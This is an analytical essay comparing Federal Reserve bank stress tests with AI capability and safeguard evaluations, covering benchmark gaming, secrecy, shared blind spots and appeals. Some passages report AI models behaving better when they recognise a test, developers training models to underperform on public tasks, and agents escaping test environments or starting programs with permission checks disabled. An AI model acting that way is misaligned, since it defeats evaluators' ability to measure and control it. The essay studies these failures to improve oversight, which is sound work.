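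Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the questions, by trying many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores were independent, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average.

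In these examples, the developer wants a high score, but in a capability evaluation for hacking or biological weapons, a high score can bring stricter rules. Accidental contamination then makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer that wanted to game the test would make its model worse at the particular tasks in it. For example, it could train the model to fail at exploiting the published software flaws while leaving its ability to exploit others intact. In a safeguard evaluation, the developer could train its filters to block the published attacks without blocking slightly different ones.

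Private test sets make both kinds of gaming harder, but an evaluator must keep them private from the developer as well as the public. Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, said in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. For a separate set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Even a set that no developer has seen can leak when an evaluator uses it, because questions put to a hosted model go to its developer's servers. To prevent this, the evaluator has to run the model on its own computers or ensure that the developer does not keep the questions.

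### Models that recognize a test

Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from recognizing that it is taking a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to make this distinction.

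Some models are also less likely to break rules covertly when they think someone is testing them (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). This could make tests of conduct very misleading. If a model misbehaved in 2% of real tasks but recognized 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, an evaluator would see about two cases of misbehavior in 1,000 tests instead of 20.

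A bank's managers can rearrange its loan book before the reporting date, but a mortgage does not become less likely to default because the Fed is examining it. Examiners can also compare the bank's filings with its records. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, so an evaluator has to make the test resemble real use and compare the results with what the model does after release.

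Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for evaluations of hacking ability. A model can behave well in a test by following the rules, but to hide an ability it has to fail at tasks it could do. An evaluator can make hiding an ability harder by training the model to do its best on similar tasks and then testing it again.

### How well secrecy suits the American benchmark

The case for secrecy is unusually strong for the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Its tasks could include real, unfixed software flaws, so publishing them might help attackers as well as developers.

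But more is secret about the benchmark than about the test in Leitner and Williams's model, where the bank knows the pass mark and what will happen if it fails. The American government has also classified the benchmark's threshold, and the consequences of crossing it are unclear. The order provides only for early access by the government and trusted partners, but the administration has reportedly blocked several models. A developer that expects a month's delay may ignore the benchmark, while one that fears losing a product may remove useful programming skills from its model. The theory does not support leaving developers to guess the threshold or the penalty.

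A developer might still learn roughly where the threshold is, because it can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it had 31 versions of a model, ranked by hacking ability, it could find the strongest version below the threshold with five yes-or-no answers. The government could prevent this by limiting how many versions each developer can submit.

The bigger problem is that almost no one outside the government can tell whether the benchmark works. If it is too easy, or gives some models poor tools, developers may not have enough information to notice. The government could let a few independent experts with security clearances examine the tasks and repeat some of the runs, then publish their overall verdict. It could also publish the general method, the number of attempts each model gets and the rule for setting the threshold, without describing any flaws.

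### Publishing part of the test

An evaluator has several ways to let outsiders check a test without giving developers all the questions.

| Design | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods, private tasks | Outsiders can criticize the tools, computing budget and scoring | They cannot spot a faulty task |
| Sample tasks | Developers can make sure their models work with the test software | The samples may show developers what to tune for |
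| Delayed release | Outsiders can recheck old results | The evaluator needs new tasks, and some old ones stay dangerous |
| Rotation | Leaked tasks lose their value over time | Scores from different years are harder to compare |

The Fed has tried something like the first two. From 2019 it published more about its equations and variables, and the loss rates its models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios. Barr argued in 2025 that this was enough to keep banks well informed, but Bowman had said in 2024 that they still struggled to anticipate their results. Sample tasks might work better for AI if they are meant to show developers the format, since developers can prepare for a test without predicting their exact scores.

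Comparing scores on public and private tasks can also reveal gaming. If a model completes 40% of 100 public hacking tasks and 60% of 300 private ones, the difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 11. If the two sets are equally difficult, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the evaluator should ask whether the developer trained the model to fail the public tasks. A 5-point difference would not justify suspicion.

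The evaluator could replace a quarter of its tasks each year. If the whole set leaked, three quarters of the next year's test would still be compromised, and replacing every leaked task would take four years. The tasks kept from one year to the next would let the evaluator check whether models had improved or the new tasks were just easier. For a test of 400 tasks, the evaluator would have to write 100 good ones every year, which is expensive when each requires a realistic computer network.

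Timing can also make a test harder to game. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenario on October 24, 2025, a week after the date it measured banks' trading positions, so banks could not adjust the measured positions in response. An AI evaluator could likewise require a developer to submit a finished model before revealing any tasks. To prove that it had not changed the tasks after the submission, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of them beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Requiring submission first would prevent the developer from training that model on the revealed tasks, but the developer could still train its next model on any tasks it had seen.

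Releasing test tasks after a delay suits some hazards better than others. An evaluator can publish a hacking task once users of the vulnerable software have installed a fix, and outsiders can then look for scoring errors. Instructions for making a biological weapon remain dangerous however old they are, so only reviewers with security clearances could check tasks that involve them.

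## Shared blind spots when every firm prepares for one test

A common stress test can leave every bank exposed to the same danger. In 2013, Bernanke gave this as a reason for not publishing the Fed's models in full. He feared that banks would copy the Fed's models to pass the test more easily and stop maintaining their own risk systems. Every model has blind spots, so the result could be a "model monoculture" in which all the banks overlooked the same risk.

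Suppose ten banks use ten different models, and only one underestimates losses on office buildings. A collapse in office rents then surprises one bank. If all ten banks use the Fed's model and it contains that error, the collapse surprises all of them, and no healthy bank is left to take over the others' customers.

A common test can create a shared weakness in two ways. The regulator may leave a danger out of the test, so no bank has to hold capital against it. Banks may also move their money into whatever the test treats lightly and end up with similar portfolios. Barr (2023) warned of both in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*.

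Company-run tests were meant to keep other models in use, but fewer banks now have to run them. Originally, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to do so. Since the 2019 reforms, only the eight most systemically important banks have had to run one every year, and banks with less than $250 billion are mostly exempt, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on Risk.net. The article also cites Bill Dudley, who as president of the New York Fed in 2011 compared a regulator that only ran its own tests to a parent who solves a child's homework problems and never finds out whether the child can do them.

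### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies and their investors deposited money, most of which the bank put into long-term bonds. Interest rates then rose sharply, which reduced the value of the bonds. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

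The bank had never taken the Fed's stress test. Its parent company had passed the $100 billion threshold and was formally subject to the test every two years, but the rules gave growing banks time to prepare. Its first test would have come in 2024, and its first stress capital buffer would have taken effect on October 1 of that year. Under the rules before the 2018 law and the changes that followed it, the first test would have come in 2020.

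Two other large banks failed in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains that the Fed's special rules for large banks did not cover them because neither belonged to a bank holding company. None of the three banks had passed a Fed stress test before failing. Their failures are evidence of gaps in the tests' coverage as well as a gap in the scenario.

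The Fed's scenario did not test for rising interest rates, however. The Fed's policy requires a severe scenario in which unemployment rises to at least 10% and house prices fall steeply. Barr pointed out that such recessions have usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% annual interest and market rates rise to 4%, the bond is worth only about $80, because new bonds pay more. If rates fall to 0.5%, it is worth about $110. Silicon Valley Bank's most dangerous investment would therefore have gained value in the Fed's scenario.

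Greg Feldberg of Yale, a former Fed analyst, told Congress that even a scenario with rising rates would not necessarily have raised the bank's capital requirement (Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*). He cited an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, who argued that higher rates would also have increased the bank's projected interest income and offset part of the loss. In early 2022, the bank's managers also expected higher rates to increase its interest income. By October they were forecasting a decline, and the Fed's review found that rising rates had hurt the bank's net interest income as well as its bonds. Even a well-chosen scenario can therefore produce a wrong result if the model misjudges how depositors will behave.

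Feldberg thought a simpler rule would have worked better. An international standard, which American regulators never adopted, flags a bank if a change in interest rates would cost it more than 15% of its main capital. Silicon Valley Bank's public filings showed that a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce the economic value of its equity (the current value of its assets minus that of its debts) by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. No rule attached a consequence to these figures. The 15% limit uses a different denominator, but Feldberg had no doubt that the bank would have broken it.

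### How banks moved toward the test

Bräuning and Fillat's *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* examines whether stress tests make banks more alike, following 19 tested banks from 2011 to 2016. It compares how each bank divided its money among types of assets, and how it divided its business loans by credit rating, industry and region. On average, the tested banks' portfolios became more than 5% more similar, while those of large untested banks hardly changed. The similarity score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether 5% is a lot.

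The banks converged because those with poor results cut the kinds of loans that had lost the most in the test. They did not make more of the loans that had done well. Bräuning and Fillat compared different banks' lending to the same company, which makes it unlikely that lending fell simply because borrowers wanted less credit. Investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more at companies that borrowed only from banks with poor results than at comparable companies.

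Each bank became more diversified, yet the banking system became more concentrated. This can happen because banks that concentrate on different sectors can balance each other out. Suppose one bank lends only to factories and another of the same size lends only to shops. A standard index of concentration adds the squares of the portfolio shares, so it is 1 for each bank and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for the two combined. If both banks switch to 60% factories and 40% shops, the index falls to 0.52 for each bank but rises to 0.52 for the system. Each bank is now safer on its own, but a slump in manufacturing would hurt both.

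Stock prices show a larger change. In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021) measured how closely pairs of bank stocks moved together after removing market-wide movements. The average correlation was at most 0.10 before the 2008 crisis and about 0.40 by the end of 2019. The tests probably explain only part of this increase, since the correlation rose just 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. They also found that tested banks became more exposed to a source of risk unrelated to the variables in the Fed's scenarios, as one would expect if banks were moving toward risks the test left out.

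Regulators wanted some of this shift. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* describes a study of lending from 2012 to 2015. When a bank's stress-test result was 1.4 percentage points worse, a typical difference, its small-business lending fell 2.5% more in the riskiest counties than in the safest. The bank also charged these borrowers 0.38 percentage points more where it had branches and 0.14 points more elsewhere. Total small-business lending did not fall, apparently because small local banks took over the customers. This moved risk to lenders outside the test but also spread it among more banks.

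The evidence that American banks' portfolios converge is fairly strong, but convergence may depend on how directly test results set capital requirements. European supervisors use judgment rather than a fixed formula to turn results into requirements, so banks there may have less reason to copy the portfolios that score well.

### Scenarios that differ in kind

The most direct way to cover a danger that one scenario omits is to add a second scenario. In the invented example below, one bank holds many long-term bonds and the other lends on credit cards. The figures are percentage points of the CET1 ratio, and for simplicity neither bank pays dividends.

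| | Bond-heavy bank | Card lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in a recession with falling rates | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Fall in an inflation with rising rates | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Buffer based on the recession alone | 2.5 (the floor) | 4.0 |
| Buffer based on the worse result | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Buffer based on the average | 3.0 | 3.25 |

With only the recession scenario, the card lender could reduce its buffer by moving into long-term bonds. Counting the worse result removes most of that incentive, while averaging the results understates the worse one and gives the riskier bank the lower buffer. The Fed will count the worse result of its two yearly market shocks. The drawback is that adding a scenario can raise requirements but never lower them, so a regulator that wanted to keep total capital the same would have to make every scenario milder.

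Adding scenarios doesn't help much if they differ only in severity. The Fed once tested banks against both an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" recession. According to Risk.net, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research studied the 2015 to 2017 tests and found an almost perfectly linear relationship between loan-loss rates in the two scenarios. Supervisors therefore learned almost nothing new about loans from the milder one.

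Barr preferred exploratory scenarios. Because these do not affect capital requirements, the Fed can try unusual ideas without making the requirements less predictable, and banks have less reason to game the results. The Bank of England has run such exercises since 2017. The Fed's first exploratory market shock combined a milder recession with higher inflation. Banks lost less on trading than in the official shock, but their largest counterparties were different, so the official shock had identified only some of the firms whose failure could hurt banks. Even this exercise did not cover unrealized losses from rising interest rates, the problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

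Exploratory scenarios help only if someone acts on the results. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and examiners had still not made it fix its main problems. The Fed ran a wider set of exploratory scenarios in 2024, but the scenario that sets capital requirements has kept its basic form. Ranganathan (2026) points out in *Bank stress test, rest in peace* that interest rates still fell in the 2026 scenario.

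A reverse stress test begins with the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose a bank has $15 billion of capital and $100 billion of the ten-year bonds described above. A 15% fall in the bonds' value would wipe out its capital, and a rise in interest rates of only about 1.8 percentage points would cause that fall. The bank then has to decide whether such a rise is plausible, and nobody has to think of the right scenario in advance. The European Central Bank designed its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk this way, asking banks which events could cut their CET1 ratios by three percentage points. Reverse tests are good for finding dangers, but it is hard to set comparable requirements from them because each bank chooses its own events.

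### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

The American hacking benchmark covers one danger, much as the Fed's main scenario covers one kind of recession. A hacking test could have shown beforehand that the AI agents that left Anthropic's and OpenAI's test environments in 2026 had the skill to break into other systems, but not how often a model would attack a system without being asked to, or whether the developer's controls would stop it.

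In simplified form, the expected number of break-ins is:

runs × chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds × chance that the controls fail

Suppose two models score the same on a hacking test, each succeeding in 60% of its attempts, and the controls fail 10% of the time. One model attempts an unauthorized break-in once in 1,000 runs and the other once in 100,000. Over a million runs, the first would cause about 60 break-ins and the second would probably cause one or none.

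A hacking score does not measure dangerous conduct that takes little hacking skill. For example, Mythos 5.1 occasionally started helper programs with permission checks disabled. The score also does not measure other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Developers could also focus too narrowly on what the test measures, as banks did. If hacking is the only ability that has consequences for a company, the company has a reason to spend its safety budget on hacking. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi's training shows that a developer can reduce one ability while leaving most others intact. The benchmark is too new and too secret for outsiders to know whether it has narrowed developers' safety work in this way.

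A common evaluation could itself create a shared weakness. The four break-ins that Anthropic found happened during tests. If one agency tested every developer's models in the same environment, a single flaw in that environment's barriers could let any of the models out.

### How quickly a fixed test becomes too easy

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Models now score too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress.

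The odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose from about 0.05 to 41 in 14 months. If they grew at a steady rate, they doubled roughly every six weeks. At that rate, the best score on a test would rise from 20%, where the test begins to separate models well, to 80% in about six months. If an evaluator updated its test once a year, the best score could rise from 20% to nearly 99% between updates.

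Hacking tests might saturate at a different speed, but there are signs that they can also saturate quickly. On Moonshot's internal test, Kimi's score more than doubled between two versions released about three months apart. At that pace, replacing a quarter of the tasks each year would limit the damage from leaks but would not keep the test hard enough.

Once every frontier model saturates a test, the test can still show that they are all above a danger threshold, but the regulator won't know which ones need the strongest safeguards. The Fed can still tell large losses apart, because a loss in dollars has no maximum. An AI evaluator could likewise measure something open-ended, such as how large a network a model can take over or how little computing power it needs to do so.

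### Whether several evaluators would help

Suppose one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three evaluators make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But evaluators often use the same public tasks, tools and ideas about what to look for. Suppose that in 20% of cases the danger lies outside everything they test, and in the other 80% each evaluator independently has a 12.5% chance of missing it. Each still misses 30% overall, but the chance that all three do is now:

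0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

The second and third evaluators remove only a third of the risk, and they produce more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, and one flag is enough to delay a release, the chance of a mistaken delay rises from 5% with one evaluator to 14% with three. Developers would also have to support three sets of tests, and every extra organization with access to unreleased weights would give thieves another target.

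Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic, which discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR, after its own scan had missed it. Similarly, Bernanke said that differences between banks' own results and the Fed's could be informative. In both cases, people examined the same risk from different positions, which is more useful than repeating one method.

Having three agencies run similar hacking tasks would therefore mostly add cost. The money would be better spent on one common hacking test for comparisons, plus separate evaluators for biological risks and for models' conduct, each free to choose its own methods. One of these evaluators could also run reverse tests. It might assume that an agent has been operating outside its test environment unnoticed for a week, then work out which network connections, permissions and missing records would have made that possible. This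 might have led Anthropic to the tests with internet access that its first scan missed.

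## How a firm can contest its result

A bank that thinks the common models are wrong about it can ask the Federal Reserve Board to reconsider its stress capital buffer. Banks have made ten such requests since the procedure began in 2020. The Board refused the first eight and partly granted the last two. It has been fairly willing to correct miscalculations and mishandled data, but it has nearly always refused to change a model for a bank that says it is unusual. A frontier developer that disputed a common evaluation could meet the same reluctance, with less time to argue and perhaps no right to see the test.

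### Fifteen days to object

The Fed usually tells each bank its preliminary buffer by the end of June. A bank that objects must send a detailed explanation and may ask for an informal hearing, which the Board can refuse. The table compares the usual deadlines with Morgan Stanley's case, as described in the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley's preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025).

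| Step | Usual deadline | Morgan Stanley in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed announces the preliminary buffer | June 30 | June 27 |
| Bank requests reconsideration | 15 calendar days later | July 14, after a short extension |
| Board decides | 30 days after the request or hearing | September 26, with a corrected letter on September 30 |
| Fed confirms the final buffer | August 31 | October 3 at the latest |

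The Board therefore took 74 days instead of 30, although Morgan Stanley itself had asked it to extend the period to September 26. When the Fed announced the other banks' final requirements in August, it withheld Morgan Stanley's, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* (2025). SIFMA and the other trade groups that wrote to the Fed (2026) want banks to have 15 business days to object.

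Experts from across the Federal Reserve System review each request. They do not build or run the stress test models, but their group validates the models, so they may have to judge one that the group has already approved. They look for errors, check whether the Fed treated the bank's data appropriately, and consider whether each model operated "as intended". The Board then decides on the request.

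The Board publishes its reply but not the bank's request, and it blacks out some of the details. In the Morgan Stanley letter, it blacked out most of the disputed amounts, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot tell how much was in dispute in each argument.

### The refusals of 2020 to 2022

BMO, Capital One, Citizens, Goldman Sachs and Regions asked for reconsideration in the first round, and the Federal Reserve (2020) affirmed all five results. Glasserman and Li describe three of the banks' arguments, each about something the bank thought the models left out.

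Regions Financial pointed to its interest-rate hedges, contracts that pay out when rates fall and a bank earns less on its variable-rate loans. It expected the hedges to make its revenue much more resilient, but they took effect in 2020, and the test started from balance sheets at the end of 2019. Regions also had little to gain, because its buffer was 3.0% and the floor was 2.5%.

Citizens said the Fed's models didn't account for agreements under which other companies share the losses on some of its consumer loans. The Fed could in principle check such contracts, and any bank with similar ones could get the same treatment. But the Board left the bank's buffer at 3.4%, and Citizens Financial Group (2020) said it was disappointed. For the 2026 test, the Fed made a related change for all banks, broadening its treatment of credit card partnerships, including those that share losses. It isn't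 clear that Citizens' appeal had any influence on this change.

Goldman Sachs argued that the Fed's models lacked information about the credit quality of its mortgages. The Fed had projected that the mortgages would lose 25.9% of their value, almost ten times the next-worst rate. One bank analyst thought the loans did not fit the models because they went to wealthy clients of Goldman's private bank, according to The Irish Times' *Why the Fed thinks Goldman is America's riskiest bank*. Trading and counterparty losses contributed more to Goldman's high buffer than the mortgages did. The Fed projected $18.4 billion of these losses, compared with $9.8 billion on all of Goldman's loans.

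The Board told Goldman that it would keep to its principle of building industry-level models and "not modify the existing results of these models". It gave similar answers to the other four banks.

On September 4, less than four weeks after the refusals, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it had miscalculated loss rates on certain public welfare investments, which made projected losses too high at five banks. Correcting the error lowered Goldman's total capital requirement from 13.7% to 13.6% and Morgan Stanley's from 13.4% to 13.2%. Goldman had appealed, and reviewers had checked its results for errors, but the Board had affirmed them without correcting this one. Morgan Stanley had not appealed.

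HSBC made a request in the 2021 round, according to Banking Exchange's *Top banks capital buffers revealed*. Bank of America and Huntington made requests in 2022, according to Reg Report's *Fed stays course on large bank capital levels* (2022). All three requests failed, and no bank made one in 2023.

### Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley win in part

Goldman tried again in 2024 and became the first bank to succeed. It made four arguments, two of them about unusual expenses from selling the home-improvement lender GreenSky and writing down some investments. The Fed's models use recent expenses to project future ones, so a one-time cost can count several times. In a simplified model that carries forward the average of the past eight quarters, a single $800 million expense would add $100 million to each of the nine projected quarters, or $900 million in all.

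According to the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2024), the Board agreed that these costs were unlikely to recur and adjusted the data, but maintained that the models had worked as intended. It rejected Goldman's other two arguments, that the revenue models reacted too strongly to recent results and that total assets were a poor guide to expenses. Goldman's buffer fell from 6.4% to 6.2%, and the Fed later lowered it to 6.1%, according to Banking Dive.

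Morgan Stanley made 14 arguments in 2025 and won two, which reduced its buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a cut of that size would free $4 billion of equity.

Morgan Stanley's first successful argument concerned loans it carries at market value. The Fed's assumptions about losses after default and how much borrowers would draw from unused credit lines had placed too much of the projected loss in the early quarters. This raised the buffer, which depends on the lowest projected capital ratio. The Board attributed the problem to the assumptions and the "unique composition" of the portfolio, and adopted lower assumptions based on data from Morgan Stanley and other large banks.

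The second concerned the default of the bank's largest counterparty. The Fed assumes that every bank recovers 10% of what such a counterparty owes, and Morgan Stanley argued that this was too low for its counterparty. The Board kept the 10% assumption but ruled in the bank's favor on a different ground. It decided that the counterparty, whose name it blacked out, resembled the governments and international institutions that the test already excludes, so it used the bank's second-largest counterparty instead.

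If the two successes had fallen randomly among the ten requests, the chance that they would be the two most recent was 1 in 45. Something probably changed, but two cases are too few to show whether the banks had learned to make better arguments or the Board had become more receptive.

### Correcting an error or changing the model

The table groups the disputes and corrections by what went wrong. It includes two results that the Federal Reserve (2023) revised, without an appeal, because the banks had submitted incorrect data.

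| Problem | Case | What the Fed did |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed miscalculated a loss rate | Public welfare investments, 2020 | Corrected it for all five banks affected |
| Banks submitted wrong data | Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon, 2023 | Corrected the results, which left both buffers unchanged |
| The Fed treated one-time costs as normal | Goldman Sachs, 2024 | Adjusted the data |
| The Fed included a counterparty similar to those it excludes | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Used the next-largest one |
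| A model misfired on an unusual portfolio | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Changed the assumptions for that bank |
| A model left out a feature of the bank | Regions, Citizens and Goldman Sachs, 2020 | Refused to change the model |

A bank has the best chance of contesting its result successfully if it can show that the Fed departed from its own method. Showing that the method is inaccurate does not help much, because a model can work as intended and still be wrong about a bank. Morgan Stanley, for example, complained that the Fed projected its losses from fraud, lawsuits and similar events partly from the bank's total assets. The Board replied that it had not designed the model to capture each firm's business mix and internal controls.

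The decision on Morgan Stanley's loans is hard to fit into this scheme. In the same letter, the Board restated its policy of not adjusting projections for individual firms, then gave Morgan Stanley lower loss assumptions because it said the model had not functioned correctly for the firm's portfolio. Goldman could have made the same argument about its mortgages in 2020. Whether the Board treats a complaint as pointing to an error can depend on how broadly it describes the model's purpose.

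The label also affects when a change takes effect. The Fed phases in a model change over two years if it moves any bank's CET1 ratio by half a percentage point or more. Morgan Stanley received its full reduction at once.

### Who benefits from an appeal

Large firms have an advantage in preparing appeals. Fifteen days is enough for a bank that already runs its own version of the test and can compare the two sets of projections line by line. Large banks also gain more from a successful appeal. The same cut in the buffer frees five times as much equity at a bank with five times the risk-weighted assets, though both banks might need the same number of analysts and lawyers.

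The only winners so far are two big Wall Street firms, while the regional banks Citizens, Regions and Huntington all lost. But Bank of America is larger than either winner, and it lost too. Investment banks also have unusual portfolios, so the common models may make more mistakes about them. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a bank's resources from the effect of models that fit it poorly.

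Some banks may not appeal even when they have a good case. In 2020 a person at one large bank told the Financial Times that it was hard to argue confidently against a "black box". Mike Mayo, an analyst, thought Goldman Sachs should contest its result but warned that a bank that fought the Fed could be "screwed for the next century", because the Fed also supervises its daily business and can block its mergers. Goldman later appealed twice. A small AI developer that needed government contracts might be more cautious than Goldman.

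Banks have no reason to appeal a buffer that is too low, so appeals can have the same one-sided effect that Barr feared from public comments. After the unanimous Morgan Stanley decision, he hoped the Board would also adjust requirements "when they are too low", according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*.

A successful appeal should therefore lead the regulator to check every firm with the same feature. Suppose a bank shows that it loses less than the model projects because it asks for more collateral. Adding collateral to the model would lower that bank's projected losses and raise them for banks that ask for less. Those banks should get notice before their requirements rise, so the regulator could correct the first bank's result immediately and change the model for everyone in the next test.

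The Fed has moved partway toward this. After Goldman's appeal, the Board told its staff to propose collecting data on similar one-time expenses through the regular reporting forms. After Morgan Stanley's appeal, the Federal Reserve (2025) said it would consider related refinements when it proposed publishing its models.

### What developers can contest now

The EU's AI Act already gives developers some procedural rights. Before the European Commission restricts a model, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, and it must explain its reasons. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months.

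These rights apply to the Commission's legal decisions. They don't guarantee a rerun of a faulty test, which a developer with a wrong score would need most. A court case could also take longer than the model stays on the market.

The White House has kept its framework for the American hacking benchmark secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets firms appeal. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak at issue was minor. It restored access after 19 days with a new filter, and it is unclear whether officials ever accepted its argument.

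The American and British testing institutes give advice, so a developer that disagrees can publish a reply and release its model anyway. If a law attached requirements to a score, the developer would need a formal way to challenge that score.

### Evidence, judges and deadlines

To find an error, a developer needs a record of how its own model was tested, including the model version, tools, number of attempts, computing budget, outputs and any software failures. The evaluator could usually release most of this record without revealing the tasks given to other models. It should give every developer the same kind of record, including those that don't plan to appeal. According to KPMG, the Fed proposed a similar rule in 2025, under which it would generally give a bank nonpublic information about its own results as long as it gave the other tested banks similar information.

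In response to Goldman's first successful appeal, the Board also told staff to give every bank its projected CET1 ratio for all nine quarters, so that banks could see when their losses occurred.

The outputs of a classified test might themselves reveal an unfixed software flaw. A few of the developer's employees could get security clearances and examine the record in a government office. If the government refused, an independent expert with clearance could examine it on the developer's behalf. In some national security cases, British courts similarly let a cleared lawyer see evidence that the person concerned cannot.

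The people who decide the appeal should not have designed or run the test. Reviewers from the same agency would understand the test best and could start quickly, but they might hesitate to embarrass their colleagues. For the hacking benchmark, a panel could combine NSA staff who had not worked on the test with cleared experts from another agency. The panel should publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker.

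An AI developer's appeal would have to be faster than Morgan Stanley's, which took 74 days. Moonshot released two versions of Kimi about three months apart, so an appeal that long would take up most of the time before a successor appeared. An evaluator can repeat an AI test within days, whereas no one can rerun a recession to check the Fed's projection. A developer might get five working days to identify a fault, and the panel ten to check it and order a new run.

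Someone also has to decide whether the release waits. A bank keeps operating during an appeal, under its previous buffer. A new AI model has no previous result to fall back on. Let *q* be the chance that the disputed result is right, *H* the harm from releasing the model if it is, and *D* the cost of delaying the release if it is not. Waiting is better when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If 80% of disputed results are right, the developer should delay release whenever the harm from releasing the model would be more than a quarter of the loss from a needless delay. That harm can be very large for a downloadable model because the developer cannot recall it. During the dispute, the developer could offer a hosted model to a limited group of vetted customers, since it can still withdraw the model.

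### A disputed safeguard score

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 attacks on a hosted model and 24 succeed. The success rate is 12%, and the limit for public release is 5%. The developer appeals, saying the evaluator's tools were badly connected to the developer's safety filter, which let many answers reach the attacker before the filter had checked them. The test record shows the following hypothetical results.

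| | Attacks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responded | 120 | 4 | 3.3% |
| Filter timed out | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Total | 200 | 24 | 12% |

The pattern supports the developer, but the panel still has to find out why the filter timed out. If the evaluator set a time limit that departs from its published method, the score contains an error. If the filter also times out for ordinary customers when traffic is heavy, the weakness is real and the score should stand.

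The developer might also argue that in real use it would have closed the attackers' accounts after a few attempts, while the evaluator used a new account for each attack. This is a request for a different test, and the panel should refuse it for the current score because every other developer faced the same rule. But the evaluator should consider adding account monitoring to the next version of the test for all developers.

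If the evaluator set the wrong time limit, it can't just drop the 80 faulty attacks and report 3.3%. With 120 attacks left, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be above 5%. Long, complicated attacks may also be both more likely to cause a timeout and the hardest to stop.

The evaluator also should not rerun all 200 attacks, because this would give the developer a second chance to pass by luck. A product with a true rate of 6% has about a one in three chance of scoring 5% or less on one test of 200 attacks, and a better than even chance of doing so at least once in two tests. The fairest remedy is to repeat only the 80 faulty attacks with the correct time limit. If 3 of them succeed, the new total is 7 out of 200, or 3.5%, and the developer passes.

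The evaluator should then look for the same fault in its tests of other developers' models, as the Fed did when it corrected the results of all five banks in 2020. It should also look for faults that worked in developers' favor, since developers have no reason to complain about those. If the attacker's tools had crashed in 80 runs, for example, the safeguards would have appeared stronger than they were.

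## The lawsuit, public comment and the rule of September 2026

On December 24, 2024, after most of the banks' appeals had failed, five business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the Fed had set binding capital requirements without following the procedure for making rules, which would make the requirements unlawful even if the models' loss projections were accurate.

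The plaintiffs were the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League, and the national and Ohio chambers of commerce. The day before they sued, the Fed announced that it planned to change the test because of "the evolving legal landscape". ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the groups welcomed this but sued because a deadline for legal challenges was approaching.

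### What the banks argued

The Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024) begins with familiar objections to the results. For example, the Fed's 2018 scenario kept the interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds unchanged, while the 2019 scenario cut it by about 2.2 percentage points. Such a change can greatly alter a bank's projected gains and losses on the same bonds. Losses from fraud, lawsuits and similar events made up 22% of all projected losses in 2024, but the Fed published only the total for all banks and did not tell each bank its own figure.

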